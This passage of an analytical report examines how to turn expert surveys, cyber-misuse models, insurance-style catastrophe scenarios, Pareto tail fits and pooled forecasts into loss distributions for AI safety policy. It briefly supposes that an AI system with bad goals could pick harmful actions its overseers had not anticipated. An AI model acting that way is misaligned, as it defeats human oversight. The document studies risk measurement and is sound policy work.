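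| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five risks and was at least 5% for all 24. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity.

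| Risk | Catastrophic, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophic, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) were the other two that stayed above 10%. The intervals show how much the average might move with a different draw of experts, but not how far the panel as a whole might be from the truth.

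These are the most detailed figures on AI harm that anyone has collected from experts, but they are hard to use in a model for several reasons. The top severity level covers everything from a $100 billion loss, roughly a thousandth of one year's world output, to human extinction. A 21.5% chance of a loss at that level implies an expected loss of at least $21.5 billion, but if such losses average $10 trillion, the expected loss is $2.15 trillion. The experts' answers give no basis for choosing a figure within that hundredfold range.

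The thresholds for "catastrophic" are also inconsistent across areas of harm. At the official US value of a statistical life, a million deaths equal a loss of $14.2 trillion, 142 times the financial threshold for the same severity level. Using a lower value for poorer countries would narrow the gap but not close it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths.

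The scale originally set the threshold for catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion. Six experts who tried the survey while thinking aloud found that figure too low, because some of the risks, including cybercrime, already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss, which the pilot version would have counted as catastrophic, now has no level. The team decided that a sixth level would burden the experts more than it would help.

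One participant doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the damage from discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year. Over five years that comes to $100 billion, which is catastrophic, but counted year by year it falls into the gap. Another participant asked whether to count all harm from AI or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. If a biased formula replaces an equally biased official, the first count includes every bad decision and the second includes none. Policy appraisal needs the second count, but the survey left the choice to each expert.

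It would also be a mistake to combine the probabilities of the 24 risks as if they were independent, because the categories overlap (a model that helps somebody build a bioweapon fits both of the first two rows) and catastrophes probably share causes. If 18 of the risks each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, for example, the chance of at least one would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts for a combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer one.

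### Risk models for AI-enabled cyber attack

A different approach is to break one kind of harm into pieces that experts can judge separately. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. In each one,

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

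The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier steps worked. A ransomware gang, for example, has to get into the network, run its code, move between machines and encrypt the files. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. The team first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, using past incidents and one expert's review.

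They then linked the factors to tests of what AI models can do. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which the team ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. For each factor, the team picked one of the two tests and about five of its tasks, from easy to hard. For each task, they asked the expert, in effect, what the factor's value would be if that were the hardest task a model could reliably solve and the attackers had full use of that model. The answers make a curve from test score to risk. When a new model comes out, an analyst can read its risk off the curve without calling the experts together again.

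Asking experts for estimates takes a lot of work. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For a single scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, each expert had to provide up to 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with a workshop in between. For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

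Both humans and a language model gave estimates for the ransomware scenario. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the language model's. The humans' distribution also had a heavier tail, and only their tail grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Language-model stand-ins may be good enough for ranking the steps of an attack, but they did worst on the tail, which matters most for this kind of policy model.

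Some human experts also gave odd answers. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer for every task, however hard. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's, as someone aware of being an outlier perhaps should. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so evidently only some of them adjusted for disagreement. The group as a whole could also have been wrong.

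In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in October 2025 increased the expected harm, most of all in amateur phishing. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They also warn that their experts estimated the average damage per attack and their uncertainty about that average, not the spread of damage between attacks. Suppose the fitted curve for damage per attack runs from $0.5 million to $5 million and peaks at $1 million. Their formula gives a mean of (0.5 + 4 × 1 + 5)/6, or about $1.6 million. If one attack in a thousand spread through a whole industry and cost $10 billion, those attacks alone would add $10 million to the mean. An expert thinking of ordinary attacks would miss most of the expected loss, and any simulation based on that expert's estimate would miss it too. Both papers therefore recommend modelling the tail separately.

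### Bands in place of point estimates

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) think that precise probabilities for unprecedented events overstate what assessors know. Their framework, described in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, adapts a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Assessors trace a path from an AI system's capability to a harm in society. They then assign the path a likelihood band and a severity band, each spanning roughly a factor of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. The severity scale runs from marginal harm to global catastrophe. To estimate likelihood, assessors multiply the probabilities that the capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 give a likelihood of 1 in 1,000.

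The severity levels in the Delphi study are also broad, each covering a factor of about a hundred in money. The main difference is in the probabilities. Bands of odds let an assessor distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, which is hard to do by sharing out 100 points. But a Delphi expert gives a whole distribution over severity for each risk, which is closer to the damage distribution an economist needs. Bands are also imprecise. If likelihood and severity are each known only to within a factor of ten, the expected loss is known only to within a factor of a hundred. That is enough to decide which dangers to study first, but seldom enough to decide whether a rule costing 0.5% of consumption is worth having.

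### Surveys that ask only about extinction

The figures most often quoted in public debate come from much simpler questions. The medians of 5% and 10% that Jones cites come from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The 5% is the median probability respondents gave for future AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The 10% comes from respondents who were instead asked about humans being unable to control advanced AI, causing the same outcome. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely, yet the change in wording alone doubled the median.

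Neither version of the question set a time limit, so the answers are hard to use in a model that needs an annual hazard rate. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is a hazard of about 0.05% a year, but over a decade it is about 0.5% a year. The mean answer to the first version was about 16%, so using the mean instead of the 5% median more than triples the estimated risk.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions. The AI specialists' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The gap remained even though participants had months to argue and could win prizes for persuading each other. In a later project from the institute, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical,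 for weeks of reading and discussion. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Misunderstandings that discussion could clear up do not fully explain this disagreement.

The Delphi estimates are much higher than the tournament's, but different definitions of catastrophe could account for much of the gap. Saeri and colleagues report that tournament participants put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, while their own Delphi panel put it above 20% for some single risks. A catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths in the tournament, but one million was enough in the Delphi study. If deaths followed a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with a tail index of 0.5, an event 800 times as large would be 28 times less likely, and a Delphi estimate of 21.5% would fall to 0.8%.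 With an index of 1, it would fall to 0.03%. This comparison is rough because an event could count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study without killing anyone.

### How far to trust the answers

Sceptics of these surveys point out that the respondents are not a random sample. Of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 completed the survey, and other respondents volunteered through a public form. People worried about AI have more reason to spend hours on such a study, and respondents rated only the risks they had chosen to specialise in. When each member of the panel picked three top concerns from the full list, the order changed, and overreliance on AI came eighth rather than twentieth, its rank by severity. The researchers reply that a generalist could hardly tell 24 technical risks apart. This is a fair defence of the ranking but a weaker defence of the absolute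 numbers, since specialists in other fields also give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do.

The superforecasters' record on AI is a reason for caution about preferring their estimates to the specialists'. The 2022 tournament asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had thought this unlikely to happen by then, with the superforecasters giving it a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. The institute's follow-up also found that people who did better on near-term questions did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of extinction risk. So we can't use near-term accuracy to tell whether 3% or 0.38% is nearer the truth.

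Analysts can never check extinction estimates in time for the result to be useful, but they can test the parts. Murray and colleagues note that if a cyber model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures don't move, someone has to revise the model. A prediction of "a significant increase" is much harder to refute. Such tests work for the frequent steps on the way to a catastrophe, but not for the last and rarest one.

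Surveys can greatly overstate very small probabilities. Suppose everyone on a panel believes that the chance of some catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, but answers must be in whole percentage points. If one person in five rounds up to 1% and the rest round down to zero, the panel's average is 0.2%, twenty times too high. The list of options can also raise estimates, because people unsure how to divide 100 points tend to spread them across the options. If a quarter of a panel put 20 points on each of five severity levels and everyone else put nothing on "catastrophic", the average for "catastrophic" would be 5%. All 24 risks in the Delphi study stayed above 5%, even with mitigations. This doesn't prove that the scale inflated those estimates, and the team has published its data, so anyone can check. Asking for odds ("1 in how many?") reduces the rounding problem, and giving half the panel a differently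 divided scale would show how much the options affect the answers.

For policy work, the most damaging omission from a survey question may be the policy scenario that respondents should assume. A respondent might think the risk of catastrophe is 20% without new rules and 2% with them, and that governments are as likely as not to act. Asked only for the probability of catastrophe, this person would say 11%. An analyst who takes 11% as the risk without rules will conclude that the rules can prevent at most 11 percentage points of risk, when the respondent believes they would prevent 18.

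The two scenarios in the Delphi study are a real but partial improvement. The team deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, fearing that a figure such as a percentage of GDP would anchor the experts' answers without meaning much to them. As a result, one expert may have pictured voluntary testing and another a licensing regime. The probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities falls by almost ten percentage points between the scenarios, but nobody can say what that reduction would cost. Part of the reduction may also occur because risks that start high have more room to fall.

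### Asking about extreme losses directly

Climate economics offers an example of a better way to question experts. Pindyck had come to believe that large computer models of climate and the economy gave a false sense of precision, so for *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019) he surveyed economists and climate scientists instead. He asked them for the probabilities of falls in GDP of various sizes, including falls of 20% or more, if no one took further steps against climate change, and how far emissions would have to fall to avert the extreme outcomes. Because he did not ask what would cause the losses, experts could include possible disasters in their estimates without having to describe how they would happen.

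Pindyck used the experts' two answers to calculate an average cost per tonne of carbon dioxide. He divided the present value of the GDP that an extreme outcome would destroy by the total cut in emissions needed to prevent it. The result was more than $200, but it fell to between $80 and $100 when he removed outliers and kept only the experts who were confident in their answers. The estimate therefore depended heavily on which experts he included, though even the lower figures were well above those the US government was then using.

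An AI version of Pindyck's survey would ask for the probability that AI lowers world consumption by at least 10%, 20% or 50% within a stated period and under stated rules, with a separate question about deaths. It would then ask how long a delay or how tight a cap on computing power, for example, would reduce the probability of the worst losses to a given level. The first part is easy to copy, but the second is harder because safety measures can't be added up like tonnes of carbon dioxide. A year's delay may be worth a great deal if developers use it for research and nothing if they don't. Experts would also have much less science to draw on than Pindyck's did. But their answers would be in the units that a policy model uses, and would refer to a policy whose cost could be estimated.

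## Turning scenarios and answers into a loss distribution

Because Pindyck did not ask his experts what would cause the losses, nobody can check which dangers they had in mind, or whether any two of them meant the same one. Carpenter and colleagues propose the opposite approach, which they call dark speculation. One group writes a detailed story about a catastrophe that has never happened, and a second group, of insurance underwriters, estimates how likely it is and what it would cost. Each finished story adds a previously unimagined event to the damage distribution.

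### From a story to an expected loss

A story has to describe who does what, and in what order, in enough detail for an underwriter to estimate the cost. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent, makes it in a school or company laboratory, and spreads it on New York subway cars that 5,000 people ride that morning. Carpenter and colleagues also want stories to include a turning point, where a different action would have averted the loss. In the subway story, this could be the terrorist's request to the model, if someone were monitoring such requests. The agency in charge collects the underwriters' figures, adds them to the estimates for past catastrophes, publishes the result and commissions another story.

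The arithmetic is standard in insurance. A compound loss process adds up the cost of every catastrophe so far:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and Zᵢ is the cost of the i-th. In the simplest version, catastrophes arrive at an average rate of λ a year, however long ago the last one was, and their costs are independent draws from a distribution with mean ξ and standard deviation σ. Then

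expected loss per year = λξ

variance of the loss per year = λ(σ² + ξ²).

Some invented numbers show how the rows combine.

| Event | Frequency | Average loss | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software outage (observed) | 2 a year | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Failure of a power grid (imagined) | 1 in 100 years | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Engineered pandemic (imagined) | 1 in 1,000 years | $2 trillion | $2 billion |

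The total is $4 billion a year. Carpenter and colleagues call this the process-knowable risk estimate, because it covers only the risks the procedure can reveal. They compare it with the estimate of an analyst who relies on history and includes each imagined event only with probability π. On average, this analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π)λξ for each imagined event. If π is 25%, it averages $1.75 billion, which is $2.25 billion below the total. Relying on history understates the spread of losses even more than the average. If every event of a given kind cost the same, the standard deviation of the yearly loss would be about $64 billion with all three rows and less than $1 billion with the outages alone.

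### Why the storytellers should not set the odds

People who have spent weeks writing a scenario about the end of the world are badly placed to judge how likely it is. Suppose underwriters put the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year, and the writers then revise the scenario so that the loss is $100 trillion. If nobody revises the frequency, the expected loss rises from $1 billion to $100 billion a year. If the underwriters put the chance of the larger catastrophe at 1 in a million a year, the expected loss falls to $0.1 billion a year. The procedure restrains panic only if underwriters cut the frequency fast enough as the scenarios become more severe, and they are more likely to do so if they did not help write them.

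Carpenter and colleagues assume this independence rather than derive it. In practice, both groups may read the same newspapers and worry about the same things. Few underwriters have ever priced a loss as large as the ones in these stories, because private insurers can absorb at most the low tens of billions of dollars, according to Trout and colleagues.

The chance that an attack happens exactly as a detailed scenario describes, at a particular street corner at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday, is practically zero, so underwriters have to price the whole family of attacks that the scenario represents. Including two scenarios from one family would then count the same danger twice. The analyst can add scenarios together only if they do not overlap, so somebody has to decide which attacks each one covers.

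### The terrorism-insurance precedent

Part of the procedure already exists in terrorism insurance. *Terrorism Insurance* (2002), testimony by Congress's auditors at GAO, reports that US insurers began to withdraw from terrorism cover in late 2001 because they believed that nobody could estimate the frequency or size of future losses. The federal government now shares such losses with insurers and in return requires them to do some estimating. In every annual data call since 2017, the Treasury has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). It uses a new attack each year, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2026).

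The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes a scenario in which terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo jet over the data centres of Ashburn, Virginia, while malware disables a large cloud provider. Insurers must assume 100% property damage within 100 metres, 50% between 100 and 300 metres, and 25% between 300 and 500 metres. They must also assume that the cloud service returns in four equal steps over seven days. Their estimates of insured losses totalled about $14.6 billion, nearly nine tenths of it from the cyber attack. The total for the 2025 scenario, an attack in Newark, New Jersey, was $1.5 billion.

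The $14.6 billion total may combine the failures of several cloud providers, although the scenario disables only one, because the U.S. Treasury told each insurer to pick the provider whose failure would cost that insurer most. The total also excludes legal liability and uninsured losses.

More importantly for a policy model, the scenario questions cover what the attack would cost and who would pay, but not how likely it is. Every year, underwriters estimate the cost of detailed scenarios that have never happened, so the data call is a precedent for that half of dark speculation, but not for estimating probabilities.

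Insurers and modelling firms have long disputed whether anyone can put a probability on such a scenario. In a document published by the House Financial Services Committee (2006), the modelling firm RMS reported that well over 100 insurers, reinsurers and brokers were using its terrorism model. Its outputs include exceedance curves, which give the chance that losses will exceed any chosen amount. (A loss with a 0.1% chance of being exceeded in a year has a "return period" of 1,000 years.) The number of customers is evidence of demand for such curves but poor evidence that they are right, since there have been too few large attacks to check them against. RMS's worst cases also far exceed anything in the recent data calls. The Federal Insurance Office cites modelled losses of up to $625 billion for attacks with nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapons, more than forty times the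 Ashburn total.

### What the model proves and what stays unforeseen

Within their model, Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who relies on history underestimates both the mean and the variance of the loss. If this analyst gradually gets better at noticing imaginable dangers, the advantage of dark speculation shrinks over time. The best point to stop is when writing and underwriting another story would cost more than the value of the improved estimate plus anything learned about prevention.

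The result about underestimation is almost just arithmetic, since leaving positive numbers out of a sum makes it smaller. It also compares the analyst's estimate with the procedure's estimate, not with the true risk. Suppose the table above is correct, but the underwriters estimate the pandemic's frequency at ten times its true value. The procedure then gives $22 billion a year, which is $18 billion too high. An analyst who ignored the imagined events would estimate $1 billion, which is only $3 billion too low. The proofs avoid this case by assuming that the underwriters' errors average zero.

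The model also assumes that catastrophes arrive independently. Carpenter and colleagues concede that attacks may come in bursts after someone discovers a new weakness, and that damage to power grids would spread to financial markets. They say the best way to find out whether the procedure is useful is to try it, but they report no trial of it on AI.

The model takes events that nobody has imagined as given rather than estimating them. These events could become more dangerous as scenarios accumulate, because an AI system with bad goals might prefer harmful actions that its overseers had not written about. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private, although this would make it harder for experts to compare notes. They also warn that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident about what is left. An honest damage distribution includes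 a row for unforeseen events and leaves the number blank. The analyst can still work out how large that number would have to be to change a decision.

### Fitting a tail to two answers

Experts who give the chance of a loss above $10 billion and the chance of one above $100 billion have supplied two points on an exceedance curve. Policy models need the rest of it, including the part beyond the largest loss that anyone asked about. The usual choice is a Pareto tail:

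P(loss > x) = p₀ · (x/x₀)^(−α), for x of at least x₀

Here x₀ is the loss at which the tail begins, p₀ is the chance of exceeding it, and α is the tail index. Two points are enough to find α. If x₁ is the larger loss and p₁ is the chance of exceeding it, then

α = ln(p₀/p₁) / ln(x₁/x₀).

Suppose experts put the chance of a loss above $10 billion over some period at 10% and the chance of one above $100 billion at 0.5%. The ratio of the probabilities is 20 and the ratio of the losses is 10, so α = ln 20 / ln 10 = 1.30. When α is above one, the average loss beyond x₀ is αx₀/(α − 1), which is about $43 billion for x₀ = $10 billion. A loss above $10 billion has a 10% chance, so it adds about $4.3 billion to the expected loss.

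Now suppose they put the chance of a loss above $100 billion at 3%. The index becomes ln(3.33)/ln 10 = 0.52, and the average is infinite. To get a usable number, the analyst has to set a loss cap, C, and count every larger loss as C. The contribution to the expected loss is then

p₀x₀ · [1 + ((C/x₀)^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)].

In this example, p₀x₀ is $1 billion. With a cap of $100 trillion, C/x₀ is 10,000, and 10,000 to the power 0.477 is 81. The bracket is 1 + 80/0.477, or 169, so the expected loss is $169 billion. Raising the cap to $1,000 trillion increases the 81 to 243 and the expected loss to $508 billion.

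| Loss cap | Expected loss, index 1.30 | Expected loss, index 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $3.5 billion | $18 billion |
| $100 trillion | $4.1 billion | $169 billion |
| $600 trillion | $4.2 billion | $398 billion |
| $1,000 trillion | $4.2 billion | $508 billion |
| None | $4.3 billion | infinite |

The columns behave differently because losses become rarer at different rates as they grow. In the first case, losses ten times as large are twenty times as rare, so each tenfold step up the scale contributes half as much to the expected loss as the step before. In the second, they are only 3.3 times as rare, so each step contributes three times as much as the step before. Most of the expected loss then comes from the steps just below the cap, so the total depends heavily on where the cap is set.

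When the chance of a loss above $100 billion is 1%, the index equals one, which is the boundary between a finite and an infinite average loss. A panel that answers in whole percentage points can therefore hardly distinguish the two cases.

### Whether an infinite average makes sense

Infinite-mean models, the second case, are common in the study of disasters, even though no real loss is infinite. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) reviews data, including deaths in major earthquakes and pandemics, for which such models fit better overall than models with a finite mean. It also notes that nobody can be sure that any real dataset comes from an infinite-mean model. According to *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), several standard methods in statistics and decision analysis stop working in these cases. For example, the average of past losses never settles on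 a stable value and jumps whenever a new record loss occurs.

An index below one is best read as a warning that the answers place no effective limit on the loss, so the analyst has to get the limit from elsewhere. A cap of $100 trillion is roughly one year's world output, but a catastrophe that lasts for decades could cost more. The older estimate of $600 trillion for human extinction gives the third row of the table. Valuing eight billion lives at the official US figure of $14.2 million each would put the cap near $114,000 trillion and the expected loss at $4.9 trillion. All of these caps have some justification, and the highest gives an expected loss 29 times that of the lowest.

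The result also depends on how the analyst applies the cap. Counting every larger loss as $100 trillion implies about a 1 in 1,200 chance of that loss, which contributes $81 billion of the $169 billion. This is reasonable if the cap represents a real worst case, such as everyone dying. If losses above the cap are impossible, the analyst should discard that part of the curve and rescale the rest, which gives $88 billion.

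A smoother method comes from Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015). They replace each loss y with

z = L − H · ln((H − y)/(H − L)),

where L is the smallest loss in the tail and H is the largest possible one. The formula leaves small losses almost unchanged and stretches losses near H towards infinity. The analyst fits an ordinary heavy tail to z and converts the result back into an average for y, which they call the "shadow mean" because it is not immediately visible in the data. With an L of $10 billion, an H of $100 trillion and an index of 0.52, the shadow mean is about $1.49 trillion. A loss in the tail has a 10% chance of happening, so it adds about $149 billion to the expected loss. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) suggests war casualties and operational losses as possible uses. The method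 removes the pile of probability at the cap, but the analyst still has to choose H.

A more basic weakness is that a Pareto curve passes through any two points of this kind, so the fit cannot show whether the experts' beliefs follow one. A third question, about the chance of a loss above $1 trillion, would help test this. The answer should be 0.025% with the index of 1.30 and 0.9% with 0.52. If the experts' answer is very different, their beliefs do not follow a Pareto curve, and the analyst should not extend one for several more powers of ten. Losses below $10 billion need a separate estimate, from incident records or from models like those of Murray and colleagues. The analyst must also convert the experts' 10% into a rate before using it in a compound loss process. A 10% chance of at least one loss in five years corresponds to an average of 0.021 losses a year.

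### Pooling the experts

Experts seldom agree, although the discussion so far has assumed that they do. Suppose three experts put the probability of a tail loss at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. There are three common ways to combine, or pool, these estimates into a single probability.

The mean of the three answers, or "linear pool", is (0.1 + 1 + 20)/3 = 7.0%. The median is 1.0%. For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts the answers to odds of 1:999, 1:99 and 1:4, multiplies them and takes the cube root, which gives odds of about 1:73, or 1.3%. In the three-outcome example, where the tail loss takes 90% of consumption, the expected loss would be 6.8% of consumption using the mean, 1.4% using the median and 1.7% using the geometric mean of odds. The highest and lowest estimates differ by 5.4 percentage points, far more than the 0.5% cost of the safety rule in that example.

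The mean is correct if the experts hold rival theories, one of them is right, and the analyst considers each equally likely. It also preserves the shape of the disagreement when the experts supply whole distributions. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, notes that a linear pool can have fat tails or several peaks even if every expert's distribution is a normal curve. It also warns that the pool may be badly calibrated even if each expert is well calibrated. Experts may have different reasons for thinking an event unlikely, and averaging their probabilities does not combine those reasons. The mean can also depend heavily on the highest estimate. In this example, one person's estimate accounts for 95% of the 7.0%.

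*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the geometric mean of odds, or "logarithmic pool", as the arithmetic mean of the experts' log-odds. On the log-odds scale, 0.1% is about as far from 1% as 1% is from 10%, which suits people who disagree by powers of ten. The logarithmic pool also gives the same result whether the experts update on shared evidence before or after pooling. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities does not. If all three experts learn something that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten, that mean is 27% when they update first and 43% when they pool first.

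The rule's weakness is its sensitivity to very low answers. If one expert answers zero, the pooled value is zero, whatever the others think. The median avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how extreme the outer answers are, but for a tail loss that is also its main fault. If two of three experts answer zero, the median is zero and the catastrophe disappears from the model. A "trimmed" pool, which drops some of the forecasts before averaging the rest, is a compromise, but with three experts, dropping the highest and lowest leaves only the median.

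| Change to the three answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| The lowest is 0.0001% instead of 0.1% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 0.14% |
| The highest is 40% instead of 20% | 13.7% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Three more people repeat the 20% | 13.5% | 20% | 5.5% |

The right rule for AI depends on why the experts disagree. The worried and sceptical forecasters described earlier stayed far apart after weeks of reading the same material and arguing about it. Their disagreement seems to come more from different theories than from random error, which favours using the mean to calculate an expected loss. The mean then depends heavily on how many people from each camp the analyst invited, so the analyst should report the individual answers beside it.

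### Experts who are not independent

In forecasting tournaments, researchers have often improved a pooled probability by "extremizing" it, or pushing it further towards 0% or 100%. This makes sense because if several people have separate evidence pointing the same way, the group should be more confident than its average member. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, for a close relative of the logarithmic pool, a small push is more likely to help than to harm when the experts have different information.

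For a rare catastrophe, extremizing always lowers the estimate. Multiplying the pooled log-odds by 1.5 would turn the 1.3% in the example into 0.16%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) works out when such adjustments are justified. If the experts' reports repeat the same evidence, the plain geometric mean of odds is exact, and extremizing counts that evidence more than once. AI experts read many of the same papers and attend the same conferences, so their evidence overlaps a good deal. If every expert exaggerates their log-odds by the same factor, the analyst should divide the log-odds by that factor.

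Treating the three as fully independent would be a serious mistake. If each had entirely separate evidence and had started from even odds, it would be right to multiply their odds. That gives about 1 in 400,000, although none of them went below 1 in 1,000. If they had all started at 1% instead of 50%, the same answers would combine to 2.4%. Nobody knows what probability of an AI catastrophe an uninformed person should start from, so this method requires an extra guess and replaces none of the existing ones.

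Overlap can also push the estimate up. In the last row of the table, three colleagues of the most worried expert repeat the 20% without adding evidence. The median rises twentyfold, even though it looks like the cautious choice. An analyst who knows that four answers come from one research group can count them as one, but shared training and reading are harder to spot.

### What to pool, and when

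When a model has several inputs, the analyst can pool the experts' estimates of each input or pool the results. Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks a year that cost $100 million each, and another expects 10,000 attacks that cost $1 million each. Both expect $10 billion of damage. Averaging the inputs first gives 5,050 attacks at $50.5 million each, or $255 billion, which is far more than either expert expects. Murray and colleagues avoid this by running a separate simulation for each expert and then mixing the resulting distributions.

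With fitted tails, too, it matters whether the experts' answers are averaged before or after fitting. In the earlier example, one expert gives a 0.5% chance of a loss above $100 billion and another gives 3%. With the cap at $100 trillion, averaging the two answers first gives 1.75%, and the curve fitted to that has a tail index of 0.76 and an expected loss of $35 billion. Fitting a curve to each expert's answer and averaging the curves gives an expected loss of $86 billion. The second method is better if one of the experts is probably right, because it keeps the heavier tail instead of blending it into a moderate one that neither expert proposed.

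Scenarios, like experts, can depend on each other. Suppose ten scenarios each have a 1% chance of happening in a given year, and each would cause a loss of $1 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion whether or not they are independent. If they are independent, there is a 9.6% chance of at least one in a year, and the chance of all ten is negligible. If they happen only together, from a single cause such as a flaw in a model that every sector uses, there is a 1% chance of losing $10 trillion and otherwise no loss. This difference does not affect a model that uses only the expected loss, as long as the losses add up. They may not, because a blackout does more harm when a pandemic has already filled the hospitals.

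## Valuing prevention before any correction

An analyst with a damage distribution can ask how much to pay to change it. The analyst can answer this with ordinary expected-utility analysis and no tail correction, by weighting the utility of each outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each plan and picking the plan with the highest total. Jones does this in his model of safety spending. In the cases he tabulates, the best plan costs between 6% and 30% of GDP every year, which is large enough that adding a risk premium might seem unnecessary.

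### The spending decision

A representative person has income y during a first period of T years and divides it between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. At the end of the period AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. Survivors have a future worth V, which the person discounts by β. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV, where c + x = y.

Moving a dollar from consumption to safety costs u′(c) in utility now and raises the chance of survival by −δ′(x). At the best level of spending, the cost and the benefit of the last dollar are equal:

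u′(c) = −δ′(x) · βV

Now multiply both sides by x and divide by u′(c)c. The left side becomes x/c, which equals s/(1 − s) if s is the share of income that goes to safety. The right side splits into three factors:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is −δ′(x)x/δ(x), the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Risk is δ(x). The value of life is βV/(u′(c)c), the worth of a person's remaining years measured in years of current consumption. With a value of a statistical life of $10 million and US consumption of $56,000 per person, it is about 180. (The figure of 6 in Jones's earlier model was for a single year of life.)

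For a rough answer, Jones puts in numbers that he considers low:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

An effectiveness of 0.01 means that spending 1% more would lower a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. Jones considers this value plausible but has no measurement to support it. The rough calculation also holds effectiveness constant, which implies that the first dollar does unlimited good. Spending nothing can therefore never be optimal in the rough calculation, though it can be in the full model.

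### From 1.8% to 15.8%

In the full model, the risk falls along a curve:

δ(x) = δ₀ · (1 − φ + φe^(−αx))

Without spending on prevention, the risk is δ₀. Unlimited spending would remove a share φ of it, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones calibrates α from the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate.

| Parameter | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
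|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

In the baseline case, spending a whole year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Relative risk aversion is 2, the discount rate is 1% a year, and future generations are given no weight. Jones also reduces the value of life to about 120 years of consumption, because a 40-year-old will have only 30 of their expected 40 remaining years left when the risk arrives.

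| Case | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
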